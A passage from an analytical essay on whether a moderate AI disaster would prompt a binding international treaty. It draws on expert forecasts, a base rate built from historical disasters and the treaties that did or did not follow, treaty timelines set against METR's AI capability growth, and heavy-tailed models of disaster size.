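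The later study, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), turned ideas from interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters into 75 questions. A conditional tree is a diagram that branches according to whether each event happens and shows how the estimated risk changes along each branch. In this study, the risk was that AI would help reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. Four to six experts and seven or eight superforecasters answered each question in the main survey.

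The question rated most informative for 2030 was whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections, travel, the internet, housing or jobs. Five experts put the chance of this at 37 per cent on average, and would nearly double their estimate of the risk if it happened. The eight superforecasters would raise theirs thirteenfold on average, but nearly all of that increase came from one person, who thought the event very unlikely and would raise the estimate a hundredfold. The other seven would hardly change theirs on average. The differences in how informative the questions were rated were not statistically significant, and McCaslin and colleagues warn readers not to put much weight on the ratings.

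One question in that study came close to testing the chain of steps. Seven superforecasters gave a 6 per cent chance that AI systems would kill more than a million people by 2050, without anyone intending it, and that experts would then judge that the world's response had not noticeably reduced the risk of a repeat. That figure combines the chance of the disaster with the chance of a poor response, so it is not enough to work out how often they would expect governments to respond well. Neither set of estimates compares the chance of a treaty after a warning shot with the chance without one, which is what a campaigner would most want to know.

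The earlier study has a little evidence of how people actually changed their minds, rather than how they expected to. Six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their estimates of the risk during the project, one of them from 60 per cent to 30. Three of the six, including that participant, attributed the change to the political and public attention AI received after GPT-4's release in March 2023, although no disaster had happened. Three people is a very small sample, however, and the attention that reassured them did not lead to a treaty.

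## How often disasters have led to binding international agreements

Forecasters have not estimated how often disasters lead to treaties, so the best substitute is the historical record. It can supply a base rate, the share of comparable past cases in which an outcome occurred. If three in ten comparable disasters led to a treaty, the base rate would be 30 per cent, and someone with no better information could start there and adjust for how AI differs.

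A list of treaties that followed disasters can help explain how a disaster leads to a treaty, but it cannot show how often that happens, because it leaves out disasters that no treaty followed. Governments adopted the first convention on safety at sea after the Titanic sank in 1912, conventions on oil pollution after the tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off England in 1967, and two nuclear conventions after Chernobyl. The list would not include the Doña Paz, a Philippine ferry that collided with an oil tanker in December 1987. More than 4,000 people died, nearly three times as many as on the Titanic, but no treaty followed, and few people outside the Philippines remember the disaster.

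### A rule for choosing the disasters

The remedy is to choose disasters by a rule that ignores what governments did afterwards, and only then to look up the response. The rule used here covers sudden events since 1900 in five fields:

- **Nuclear power:** every accident at a civilian power station with a rating of 5 or more on the seven-level international scale
- **Shipping:** the three deadliest sinkings outside wartime, on the usual death tolls
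- **Chemicals:** the deadliest industrial accident, since no other comes close
- **Disease:** the largest epidemics of influenza, SARS, Ebola and Covid-19
- **Weapons:** the deadliest attacks on civilians with nuclear and with chemical weapons

AIDS is missing because it spread over decades and has no clear date to count from. The ozone hole is missing because it was a discovery, whereas an AI Chernobyl has to do serious damage. The Torrey Canyon oil spill is missing because the rule ranks shipping disasters by deaths.

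Anyone who writes such a rule today knows how most of the cases turned out, so the rule cannot be completely blind to outcomes. Deciding which diseases to include takes the most judgement. SARS, for example, killed fewer people than ordinary influenza kills in a week, and it qualifies only because it was a new disease that frightened governments.

The table gives the most binding response within five years of each event.

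| Event | Deaths | Serious harm in several countries? | Response within five years | Type of response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic, 1912 | About 1,500 | Yes | Convention on safety at sea, 1914; never took effect as planned | New treaty |
| Influenza, 1918 | Tens of millions | Yes | No treaty on influenza | Nothing |
| Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 1945 | 110,000 to 210,000 | No (wartime attack) | Talks on international control failed | Nothing |
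| Three Mile Island, 1979 | None | No | Voluntary safety reviews | Non-binding |
| Bhopal, 1984 | Several thousand | No | Voluntary UN programme on local emergency plans | Non-binding |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | About 30 early deaths | Yes | Two conventions, both in force by 1987 | New treaty |
| Doña Paz, 1987 | Over 4,000 | No | No treaty | Nothing |
| Halabja gas attack, Iraq, 1988 | Up to 5,000 | No | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993; in force 1997 | New treaty |
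| Le Joola ferry, Senegal, 2002 | Over 1,800 | No | No treaty | Nothing |
| SARS, 2003 | About 800 | Yes | Revised health regulations, 2005; in force 2007 | Revision |
| Fukushima, 2011 | One from radiation, by the official count | No | Action plan, 2011; declaration, 2015 | Non-binding |
| Ebola, 2014 | About 11,300 | Yes | New emergency programme at the World Health Organization | Non-binding |
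| Covid-19, 2020 | Over 7 million reported | Yes | Amended health regulations, 2024 | Revision |

### Three Mile Island and Bhopal

On 28 March 1979 a cooling fault, made worse by mechanical failures and operators' mistakes, melted part of a reactor core at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped and nobody died. But about 140,000 people left their homes, partly because officials contradicted one another and partly because a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant had opened 12 days earlier.

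Other governments paid close attention. France and the Netherlands sent observers, protesters in Germany demonstrated against nuclear power, and the accident intensified an existing debate about it in Sweden. But no other government pressed for a treaty. The accident had exposed weak regulation and poor training, which the United States could correct by itself, and it had harmed no other country. In 1982 the IAEA began sending teams to review how plants were run, but only when the host government asked.

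Blix wanted to expand these visits after Chernobyl, and the guidelines behind the 1986 treaties also date from the years between the two accidents. Three Mile Island counts as a failure in the table, but work that followed it made the 1986 treaties easier to write.

The 1984 disaster in Bhopal, India, is harder to reconcile with the view that enough deaths will force governments to agree. On the night of 2 December, methyl isocyanate, a poisonous gas, leaked from a pesticide plant run by an Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. Several thousand people died within days, and the Indian authorities later counted more than half a million injured.

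The gas stayed in and around one city, so no other government had victims of its own. The international dispute was about who should pay, and Union Carbide settled it in 1989 for $470 million. The United States passed a law in 1986 that made companies tell local people which dangerous chemicals they kept. The United Nations Environment Programme started a voluntary programme in 1988 to help towns near hazardous plants plan for emergencies. The International Labour Organization, a UN agency, adopted a convention on chemicals at work in 1990 and another on major industrial accidents in 1993. Both came after the five-year limit, and only about twenty states have joined the second.

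### SARS and Ebola

SARS, a severe respiratory disease, appeared in southern China in late 2002 and spread to nearly thirty countries before health authorities contained it in mid-2003. China's government, like the Soviet government after Chernobyl, was slow to tell other countries. The International Health Regulations, the main global rules on reporting disease, then required states to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China had no duty under them to report a new infection.

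Member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) closed that gap in 2005. The revised regulations require a government to report, within 24 hours of assessing it, any event that could become an international emergency. They also let the WHO act on information from other sources, which makes it harder for a government to hide an event by not reporting it. The regulations bind every WHO member that does not opt out. A revision can therefore reach more states than a new treaty would, so it may be unfair to judge SARS less successful than Chernobyl at bringing about binding agreements.

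The WHO's members had asked for a revision in 1995, however, and work on it was slow until SARS. The epidemic probably sped up the new rules and perhaps made them stronger, but it had less to do with the decision to write them.

The Ebola epidemic in West Africa killed about fourteen times as many people as SARS, but unlike SARS, it did not lead states to accept new binding duties. The WHO confirmed the outbreak in Guinea in March 2014 but did not declare an international emergency until August, which critics said was far too late. Some governments also restricted travel from the affected countries against WHO advice. Experts called for better international coordination, as they had after earlier outbreaks, and the WHO set up an emergency fund and a new emergency programme.

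One possible reason that Ebola did not lead to a new treaty is that the rules already existed. After SARS, lawyers could add a duty that the rules lacked, but Ebola showed that states and the WHO were not doing what the existing regulations expected of them. Poor countries needed laboratories and health workers, and the WHO needed money and a willingness to offend its members. A new treaty alone would not have supplied these.

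### Fukushima

Fukushima is the closest comparison with Chernobyl. Both accidents have the highest rating on the international scale for nuclear accidents, and the IAEA could host talks after both. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut power to the Japanese plant's cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. Much of the radioactive material blew out over the Pacific, so neighbouring countries suffered little direct harm.

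After the Fukushima accident, several governments wanted binding rules. Nicolas Sarkozy, the French president, called for mandatory safety inspections and a rapid action force for nuclear disasters. Germany, Switzerland, Canada, Denmark and Singapore also wanted stricter measures, according to Eco-Business' *IAEA states back post-Fukushima nuclear safety plan*. The United States, China, India and Pakistan insisted that safety was the responsibility of national authorities. The IAEA sought a compromise, and its third draft only encouraged countries to host international reviews, according to Reuters' *UN nuclear safety proposals weakened* (2011). All 151 member states endorsed the final action plan in September 2011 (IAEA, 2011). It covered 12 areas, from emergency planning to research, but was not binding.

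Switzerland then proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety so that safety standards for new plants would also apply to old ones, which would have strengthened the weakest part of the convention. World Nuclear News' *Regulators decide against convention change* quotes Hans Wanner, Switzerland's top nuclear safety official, saying that too many countries would have been unable to ratify the change "for domestic reasons". Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* gives more weight to the resistance of big nuclear powers. In February 2015, after a ten-month campaign, the parties unanimously adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

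The accident had some legal effects that the table omits. The European Union tightened its binding rules on nuclear safety in 2014. Japan's ratification in January 2015 brought into force a treaty on compensation for nuclear damage that governments had adopted in 1997. Disasters can thus lead states to join existing treaties, which is easier than negotiating new ones.

The difference between 1986 and 2011 weakens the case that a disaster would overcome resistance. The 1986 conventions required little of a government until it had an accident. The Swiss amendment would have required owners of old reactors to spend money on them or close them, and the countries with many old reactors could block it. An AI treaty that limited the training of powerful models would be more like the Swiss amendment, because it would immediately burden the few countries that lead in AI.

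### Counting the cases

The base rate depends heavily on what counts as success.

| Definition of success within five years | Cases that meet it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| New treaty adopted and in force | Chernobyl | 1 of 13 (8%) |
| New treaty adopted | Also Titanic and Halabja | 3 of 13 (23%) |
| Any binding rules adopted, including revisions | Also SARS and Covid-19 | 5 of 13 (38%) |
| Any joint response, including non-binding ones | Also Three Mile Island, Bhopal, Fukushima and Ebola | 9 of 13 (69%) |

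Most great disasters have led to international action, but only one in thirteen has produced a new treaty in force within five years. The second and third definitions matter most for the hope of an AI Chernobyl. Supporters want more than a plan that states may ignore, and a treaty's entry into force can be delayed for reasons unrelated to the disaster, as when the First World War stopped the Titanic convention from taking effect.

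The choice of cases also changes the result. Adding the Torrey Canyon would raise the share with a new treaty to 4 of 14, or 29 per cent. Leaving out the two ferries, on the grounds that a sinking on a domestic route could hardly alarm other governments, would make it 3 of 11, or 27 per cent. Of the six disasters that did serious harm in several countries, two led to new treaties and four to binding rules of some kind. Of the other seven, only Halabja led to either. An AI disaster that crossed borders therefore seems more likely to lead to a binding agreement than the overall rate suggests, though six cases are very few.

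The result also depends on the five-year limit. Governments opened the Chemical Weapons Convention for signature two months before the limit for Halabja. They adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, about two months after the limit for Covid-19, counting from when the WHO called it a pandemic in March 2020. A ten-year limit would add Covid-19 and Bhopal, raising the share of disasters followed by new treaties to 5 of 13. Unless the count also considered cause, the treaties that followed Chernobyl would be counted as responses to Three Mile Island too.

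The count is lower if it excludes treaties that had other main causes. Diplomats had been negotiating a ban on chemical weapons since 1980, eight years before the Halabja attack, and the end of the Cold War probably did more than the attack to complete it. The Titanic and Chernobyl are stronger cases because nobody was negotiating the resulting treaties beforehand, although the Chernobyl drafters had guidelines to work from. That leaves 2 cases in 13, or 15 per cent, in which a disaster plainly prompted a new treaty within five years. A disaster deserves some credit for speeding up talks already under way, but there are no such talks on binding limits for advanced AI, so the lower figure is the better comparison.

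Thirteen cases are too few to give a precise percentage. Reclassifying one of them would change the share by about eight percentage points. With 3 successes, a standard calculation puts the true rate between 5 and 54 per cent, assuming the cases are a random sample of all comparable disasters. The real uncertainty is greater because they are not a random sample, and because they span more than a century in which the number of states, treaties and international organisations increased greatly.

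About one in five is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that a disaster leads to a new binding treaty within five years, so the record gives little support for confidently expecting one. This estimate covers two steps in the chain from disaster to working treaty, in which governments first see a wider danger and then adopt an agreement. Using 3 in 13 for those two steps and the earlier invented chances of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 for the others gives about 6 per cent for the whole chain.

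### What larger studies have found

Political scientists have studied the effects of disasters mostly within countries. Thomas Birkland, a scholar of public policy, developed the idea of a "focusing event", a sudden, rare and harmful event that draws officials' and the public's attention to a problem at the same time. His book *After Disaster* compares the political consequences of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) reports that most such events change which issues dominate debate in their field. They can also prompt interest groups to organise, some to widen the argument and others to contain it.

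His findings support the claim that a disaster gets attention, but attention is only one of Kingdon's three streams. The struggle between groups would also give an AI company with a damaged reputation a strong reason to present a disaster as one customer's mistake. According to *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, the effects of focusing events vary by time and field, so a rate based on nuclear power may not apply to AI.

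*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) is the largest test of whether disasters change policy. It covers 85 countries that had agreed to a UN framework for reducing disaster risk and had scored their own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 goals. It compares the change in each country's scores between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 with the number of floods, storms, earthquakes and other natural disasters in the first period, and with the deaths, losses and people affected.

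A flood that would shock one country may be routine in another, so one study compared each country's disasters with its own long-term average as a rough measure of shock, using records of 10,976 events since 1970. About three-quarters of the countries reported progress, but those with unusually many or severe disasters did no better than the rest, and the relationship was very weak and slightly negative. Japan, whose period included the 2011 earthquake and Fukushima, reported no change, while Chile, which also suffered exceptional losses, reported the second-largest improvement.

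The scores are a weak measure, because officials graded their own governments and some countries may have started near the top of the scale. Other comparisons of national reports have found some link between disasters and progress. The result is evidence against the general idea that a worse disaster produces a stronger response, but it concerns domestic policy on natural hazards, so it cannot be used to estimate the chance of a treaty.

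Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (2025), in *The Impact of Climate Disasters on Climate Action*, studied a single shock, a series of storms that struck Western Europe early in 1990. In Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg and the Netherlands, the number of disasters that year was more than four standard deviations above the national average. They compared how many laws to cut greenhouse gas emissions these four countries and their neighbours passed before and after the storms. Neither group had been passing such laws before 1990. The neighbours then began to, while the four waited until 1997. Over the decade, the four had on average 0.3 fewer laws each than if they had kept pace with their neighbours.

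The economists suggest that the damage may have led governments to spend on repairs and protection instead of prevention, but they lacked the data to test this. The gap was also only 0.3 laws in each of four countries, or little more than one law in total, so a single bill passed earlier could have changed the result considerably. The study suggests that a disaster can draw effort away from addressing its cause, but it is weak evidence that this usually happens.

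Neither study covers agreements between countries, for which there is even less evidence. Levy, Young and Zurn (1995), in *The Study of International Regimes*, reviewed research on how states form shared rules. They noted that talks often take two decades or more, and that most of the research rested on single cases or small comparisons. They also found that outside events can set negotiations back as well as help them. The outbreak of war in 1914 halted talks on governing the Svalbard islands in the Arctic for six years, and the 1920 agreement was radically different from the prewar proposals. Slow pressure can also lead to agreements without a disaster. Countries that share a river have been more likely to sign treaties about it where the climate has become hotter and drier.

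In principle, researchers could properly test whether disasters lead to treaties. Mitchell's *International Environmental Agreements (IEA) Database Project* describes a collection, begun in 2002, that aims to list every international environmental agreement. Researchers could match it against disasters chosen by a fixed rule, then compare the number of treaties in the five years after each disaster with the number in ordinary five-year periods. There seems to be no published study of this kind. Governments also adopt treaties in quiet years, so without this comparison even a share of 3 in 13 may overstate the effect of disasters.

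## How long agreements take after a disaster, and how far AI moves meanwhile

After an AI disaster, governments would be negotiating over systems that kept improving during the talks. The last step in the chain, an agreement that works in time, therefore depends on how quickly governments act.

After a disaster, governments have to start talks, adopt a text and bring it into force, and then the agreement has to change what people do. A treaty can pass quickly through one stage and spend a decade in the next, so the date of adoption alone can mislead about how long the whole process takes.

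The table gives these dates for six events. Talks "began" when governments decided to negotiate or, if they made no clear decision, when they first met or one of them made a proposal. The number in brackets is the number of full months since the event. The Cuban Missile Crisis and the discovery of the ozone hole were warning shots, not disasters.

| Event | Agreement | Talks began | Adopted or signed | In force | First effect in practice |
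|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic sinks, 15 April 1912 | Convention on safety at sea | 12 November 1913 (18) | 20 January 1914 (21) | Never; replacement on 1 January 1933 (248) | February 1914, ice patrol only (21) |
| Cuban Missile Crisis ends, 28 October 1962 | Hotline | 12 December 1962 (1) | 20 June 1963 (7) | 20 June 1963 (7) | 30 August 1963 (10) |
| Cuban Missile Crisis ends, 28 October 1962 | Limited Test Ban Treaty | 31 October 1958, before the crisis | 5 August 1963 (9) | 10 October 1963 (11) | 10 October 1963 (11) |
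| Torrey Canyon runs aground, 18 March 1967 | MARPOL | May 1967 (1) | 2 November 1973 (79) | 2 October 1983 (198) | June 1979, design of new tankers (146) |
| Ozone hole reported, 16 May 1985 | Montreal Protocol | January 1982, before the report | 16 September 1987 (28) | 1 January 1989 (43) | 1 July 1989, first limits (49) |
| Chernobyl, 26 April 1986 | Early Notification Convention | 21 May 1986 (0) | 26 September 1986 (5) | 27 October 1986 (6) | October 1986 at the earliest (5) |
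| WHO calls Covid-19 a pandemic, 11 March 2020 | Pandemic Agreement | 1 December 2021 (20) | 20 May 2025 (62) | Not yet | None yet |

### The Titanic and the Torrey Canyon

Within weeks of the Titanic's sinking, shipping lines put more lifeboats on their liners, and that spring the US Navy sent cruisers to watch for icebergs. Neither step needed a treaty. An international radio conference, which governments had planned before the sinking, opened in London in June 1912 and agreed a convention within about a month. The convention required ships to exchange messages with one another whatever make of radio they used, and it entered into force in July 1913.

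When the Titanic sank, no conference on general safety at sea was already scheduled. Britain convened one in November 1913, and the delegates signed a convention ten weeks later. It required lifeboat places for everyone on board and set up a shared ice patrol, which the United States ran. The convention was due to take effect in July 1915, but the First World War began first, and governments shelved it. They signed a replacement in 1929. The war caused the delay, not opposition to the lifeboat rules. The longer the gap between a treaty's signature and its entry into force, the more likely it is that a war, an election or a recession will disrupt the process.

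In March 1967 the tanker Torrey Canyon struck a reef off Cornwall with about 119,000 tonnes of crude oil, which fouled beaches in England and France. Shipping already had a UN agency, now called the International Maritime Organization, and its council held an emergency session within two months. In January 1969 seven oil companies signed a voluntary scheme to pay for clean-ups. Governments adopted two narrow conventions that November. One let a coastal state act on the high seas against a foreign ship that threatened it with oil, and the other made shipowners liable for the damage. Both entered into force in 1975.

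MARPOL, the broader convention on pollution from ships, took more than 16 years to enter into force. It covered chemicals, sewage and rubbish as well as oil, including the oily water that tankers routinely pumped out after washing their tanks, which put more oil into the sea than accidents did. It needed the consent of 15 states that together owned half of the world's merchant shipping. By 1976 only Jordan, Kenya and Tunisia, which had less than 1 per cent between them, had ratified it. Many governments could not yet meet the rules on chemicals.

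The convention that followed the Torrey Canyon needed further accidents to save it. A new series of tanker accidents in the winter of 1976–77 brought governments back to a conference in February 1978, which let states put off the convention's chemical rules. The conference also applied its design rules for new tankers to any large one ordered after 1 June 1979. Owners who expected the treaty to enter into force during a ship's working life therefore had reason to build to the new standard at once, four years before the treaty became binding.

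### The Cuban Missile Crisis

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Messages between the two leaders took hours to encode, send and translate, and both governments saw how dangerous that was. In December the United States proposed a direct link, and the two sides signed a memorandum on 20 June 1963. The memorandum took effect on signature because it was an executive agreement, which doesn't need ratification by a legislature. A teleprinter line between Washington and Moscow was working ten weeks later.

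The Limited Test Ban Treaty followed within weeks, but the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been discussing a ban on nuclear tests since 1958. They had failed to agree on how many inspections they would need to detect underground explosions. In August 1962, two months before the crisis, the Americans and the British proposed a draft that left out underground tests. When the three governments met in Moscow in July 1963, they agreed on such a ban in eleven days. The US Senate approved it in September, and it entered into force in October.

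The Cuban Missile Crisis probably made Kennedy and Khrushchev more willing to settle, but it did not create the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The treaty was agreed quickly because it left out the hardest question, underground testing, which the superpowers continued for decades. France and China refused to join and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

### Covid-19 and the unfinished annex

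Covid-19 killed far more people than all the other events in the table combined, and the WHO already existed to host talks. Even so, governments spent the first 20 months fighting the disease and competing for vaccines before they agreed to negotiate, and then took another 41 months to adopt the Pandemic Agreement. The WHO calls the agreement legally binding, but it does not yet bind anyone because the negotiators left the most contested part to an annex.

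The annex covers "pathogen access and benefit-sharing". Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and in return would get fair access to the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies develop from them. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers are to offer the WHO rapid access to a target of 20 per cent of what they produce, at least half of it as a donation. The annex has to specify who participates and on what terms.

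Negotiators of the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex missed their first deadline, the World Health Assembly of May 2026. Two more weeks of talks ended on 13 November without a final text, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement, reports in *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* that more rounds are due in January, February and March. States cannot sign the agreement until they have adopted the annex, and 60 of them must then ratify it. Even if negotiators meet the new deadline, the agreement will enter into force more than seven years after the pandemic began.

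Money and control explain much of the delay. Algeria, speaking for the African Group, wants pathogen materials and data to stay under the control of states or regional hubs, according to UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou to be considered for WHO group co-chair post*. A manufacturer would then need one contract with the country or hub for the data and another with the WHO for sharing the benefits. Indonesia, speaking for another group of countries, said they did not want to depend on charity in the next pandemic. Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that several countries also thought the stakes too high to rush, and that a week of talks in September ended calmly, with some progress but no consensus.

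Governments moved faster when they only had to amend existing rules. They adopted changes to the International Health Regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect for most states in September 2025.

### What shortens and lengthens the delay

An existing institution mostly speeds up the start of negotiations. The IAEA's board called a drafting meeting 25 days after Chernobyl, and the shipping agency's council met about seven weeks after the Torrey Canyon spill. An institution does much less to speed up the later stages. The same shipping agency took 16 years to bring the MARPOL treaty into force.

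A ready draft and a narrow aim help more with the middle stages. In both 1963 and 1986, negotiators worked from texts written before the shock and left out the questions that divided them most.

The need to share costs has most visibly slowed the pandemic talks, where each clause decides who pays and who receives. Rivalry between states can stop talks altogether or keep out a state whose absence weakens the agreement. The United States has left the WHO and will not join the Pandemic Agreement any time soon. Arms control between rivals has also been slow without a crisis. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons came after nine years of intermittent talks, according to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a model AI treaty published online to accompany the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

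A treaty that needs few ratifications can take effect quickly, but it may not bind its members' competitors. The 1986 conventions needed three states and entered into force almost at once. MARPOL needed states with half the world's shipping, because no government wanted its own fleet to bear costs that competitors avoided. States considering limits on AI training would have the same worry, so they would probably insist that the United States and China both join before the treaty binds anyone. The treaty would then have to wait for the US Senate to approve it by a two-thirds majority.

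An agreement to report AI incidents could therefore come within months, as the hotline did, while limits on training look more like MARPOL.

### How far AI would move during the same delays

The best-known measure of the pace of AI comes from METR, a non-profit that tests leading models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI agent is predicted to complete with a given reliability, usually 50 per cent. METR times skilled professionals on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, gives the same tasks to a model several times, and fits a curve showing how success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve reaches 50 per cent. A two-hour horizon refers to two hours of human work, which the model often finishes several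 times faster.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months. If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) during a delay of t months.

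The next table applies both rates to three historical delays. The last two columns start from a horizon of 16 hours and use a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Delay | Growth if doubling takes 4 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | 16 hours becomes (4 months) | 16 hours becomes (7 months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months (Chernobyl to adoption) | 2.4 times | 1.6 times | 38 hours | 26 hours |
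| 28 months (ozone hole to adoption) | 128 times | 16 times | 1 working year | 6 working weeks |
| 41 months (pandemic talks, decision to adoption) | About 1,200 times | 58 times | 10 working years | Just under 6 months |

If negotiators moved as fast as they did after Chernobyl in 1986, they would finish while the AI systems in use were still recognisably the ones that caused the disaster. If they took as long as they did over the ozone treaty, and the length of tasks AI can do doubled at the faster rate, they would begin when systems could do two days of an engineer's work and adopt a text when systems could do a year's. The agreement would enter into force later still.

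How much the delay matters depends on the treaty. A duty to report accidents applies equally well to weak and strong systems, but a limit on the computing power used in training becomes less effective over time, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing. The drafters of such a limit would have to guess how far the technology would have advanced by the time it took effect, or let someone change the limit afterwards.

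### Why the extrapolation is shaky

From May 2026 METR's chart carried a warning that "measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". This is because the suite has too few long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged it in January, 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by Ajeya Cotra of METR (2026), puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, going from the bottom of that interval to the top would take more than 14 months.

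The table gives growth as a multiple of a starting point, so a constant error in the time horizons cancels out, while even a small error in the doubling time compounds. In a LessWrong reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. If the true doubling time were 10 per cent longer or shorter than four months, the horizon would grow about 640-fold or 2,700-fold, respectively, over 41 months. ErnestScribbler could not test one possible bias, that METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which might change the doubling time.

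A doubling of the time horizon may also reflect more progress at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 models and found that tasks that take people about 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes, but that difficulty climbs steadily after that. So going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Early progress may therefore have looked faster than it was.

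METR's tasks also differ from most jobs because they are self-contained and a computer can mark most of them. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across kinds of work. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google contradict the forecasts based on METR's chart, and that the gap between them is widening.

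The OpenAI data do show a much lower level of ability than METR's tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, whereas METR had already credited Opus 4.6 with about 12 hours on its own tests. But by the same figures, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete at a constant success rate more than doubled in seven months. In March they completed 23 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they completed 35 per cent of tasks twice as long. Naam finds much slower growth at the stricter standard of 80 per cent success, which is the relevant one for work that nobody checks.

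The trend could also speed up. METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and estimated that scores for Anthropic's models on a general index of ability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

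In November METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still describe these abilities as "getting harder to measure" in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The figure of 1,200 is not a forecast, and the safest reading of the table is that a delay of a few months is survivable on almost any assumption, while a delay of several years is survivable only if progress slows sharply.

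### Emergency measures and executive agreements

Supporters of the Chernobyl hope can reply that the time treaties take is the wrong measure, because governments in a crisis act within days. When a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, China grounded the aircraft the next day and the United States did so two days after that, without a treaty or negotiation. Supporters can argue that governments could likewise order a handful of AI companies to stop training models.

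Binding international rules have also come quickly. On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the UN Security Council ordered every UN member to criminalise the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorists' assets, and the order was legally binding without signature or ratification. In 2013, 24 days after a gas attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to destroy Syria's chemical weapons. Ships had removed the last of the declared stock by the following June. In September 2026 the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents, with no treaty and no prior disaster.

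This reply considerably weakens the comparison in the table. If emergency orders stop the most dangerous training while diplomats work, AI would advance by far less than a factor of 128 during the 28 months a treaty takes. The United States and China are both among the five permanent members of the Security Council, each of which can veto a resolution, so an agreement between the two could quickly become law for everyone else.

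These fast agreements depended on favorable conditions. In 2001 no major power wanted to defend the attackers, and in 2013 there was already a treaty banning chemical weapons and an agency to carry out the plan. Even so, investigators later concluded that Syria had kept using chemical weapons. Executive agreements are also easy to leave. The United States withdrew from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran less than three years after concluding it.

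The closest precedent for a freeze during talks is the halt in nuclear testing that began in November 1958. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated, without a treaty or inspections. The halt lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and the United States followed within two weeks. A training run inside a data centre is much easier to hide than a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, which other countries could detect from thousands of kilometres away. Each government would therefore have more reason to suspect that the other had broken the freeze.

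## Whether the first serious AI disaster would be moderate

The "AI Chernobyl" hope depends on the first serious disaster being harmful enough to move states to act, but not so harmful that they can't spend years negotiating a treaty. Critics doubt that the first disaster would leave governments able to negotiate, because it might be too severe.

Past disasters give only a rough idea of where the band lies. Governments adopted binding rules after about 30 early deaths at Chernobyl and about 800 from SARS, but not after Ebola killed 11,300 people, so the lower limit depends on more than the death toll. At the upper end, governments could still negotiate, though slowly, after Covid-19 had killed millions. A band from 1,000 to one million deaths is a cautious working assumption.

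### Heavy tails

Wars, epidemics and accidents vary enormously in size, and the few largest account for most of the deaths. Statisticians call this pattern heavy-tailed. Large events are still much rarer than small ones, so a heavy-tailed pattern is not in itself a reason to expect the first AI disaster to be gigantic.

The simplest heavy-tailed model is a power law. Among events with a death toll of a or more, the share that kill more than x people is (a/x)^k. The exponent k sets how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. If k is 1, events ten times as large are ten times as rare, and if k is 0.5, they are only about three times as rare. The chance that an event in this group kills fewer than b people is 1 − (a/b)^k. For a band from 1,000 to one million deaths, this chance is about 97 per cent when k is 0.5 and 87 per cent when k is 0.3.

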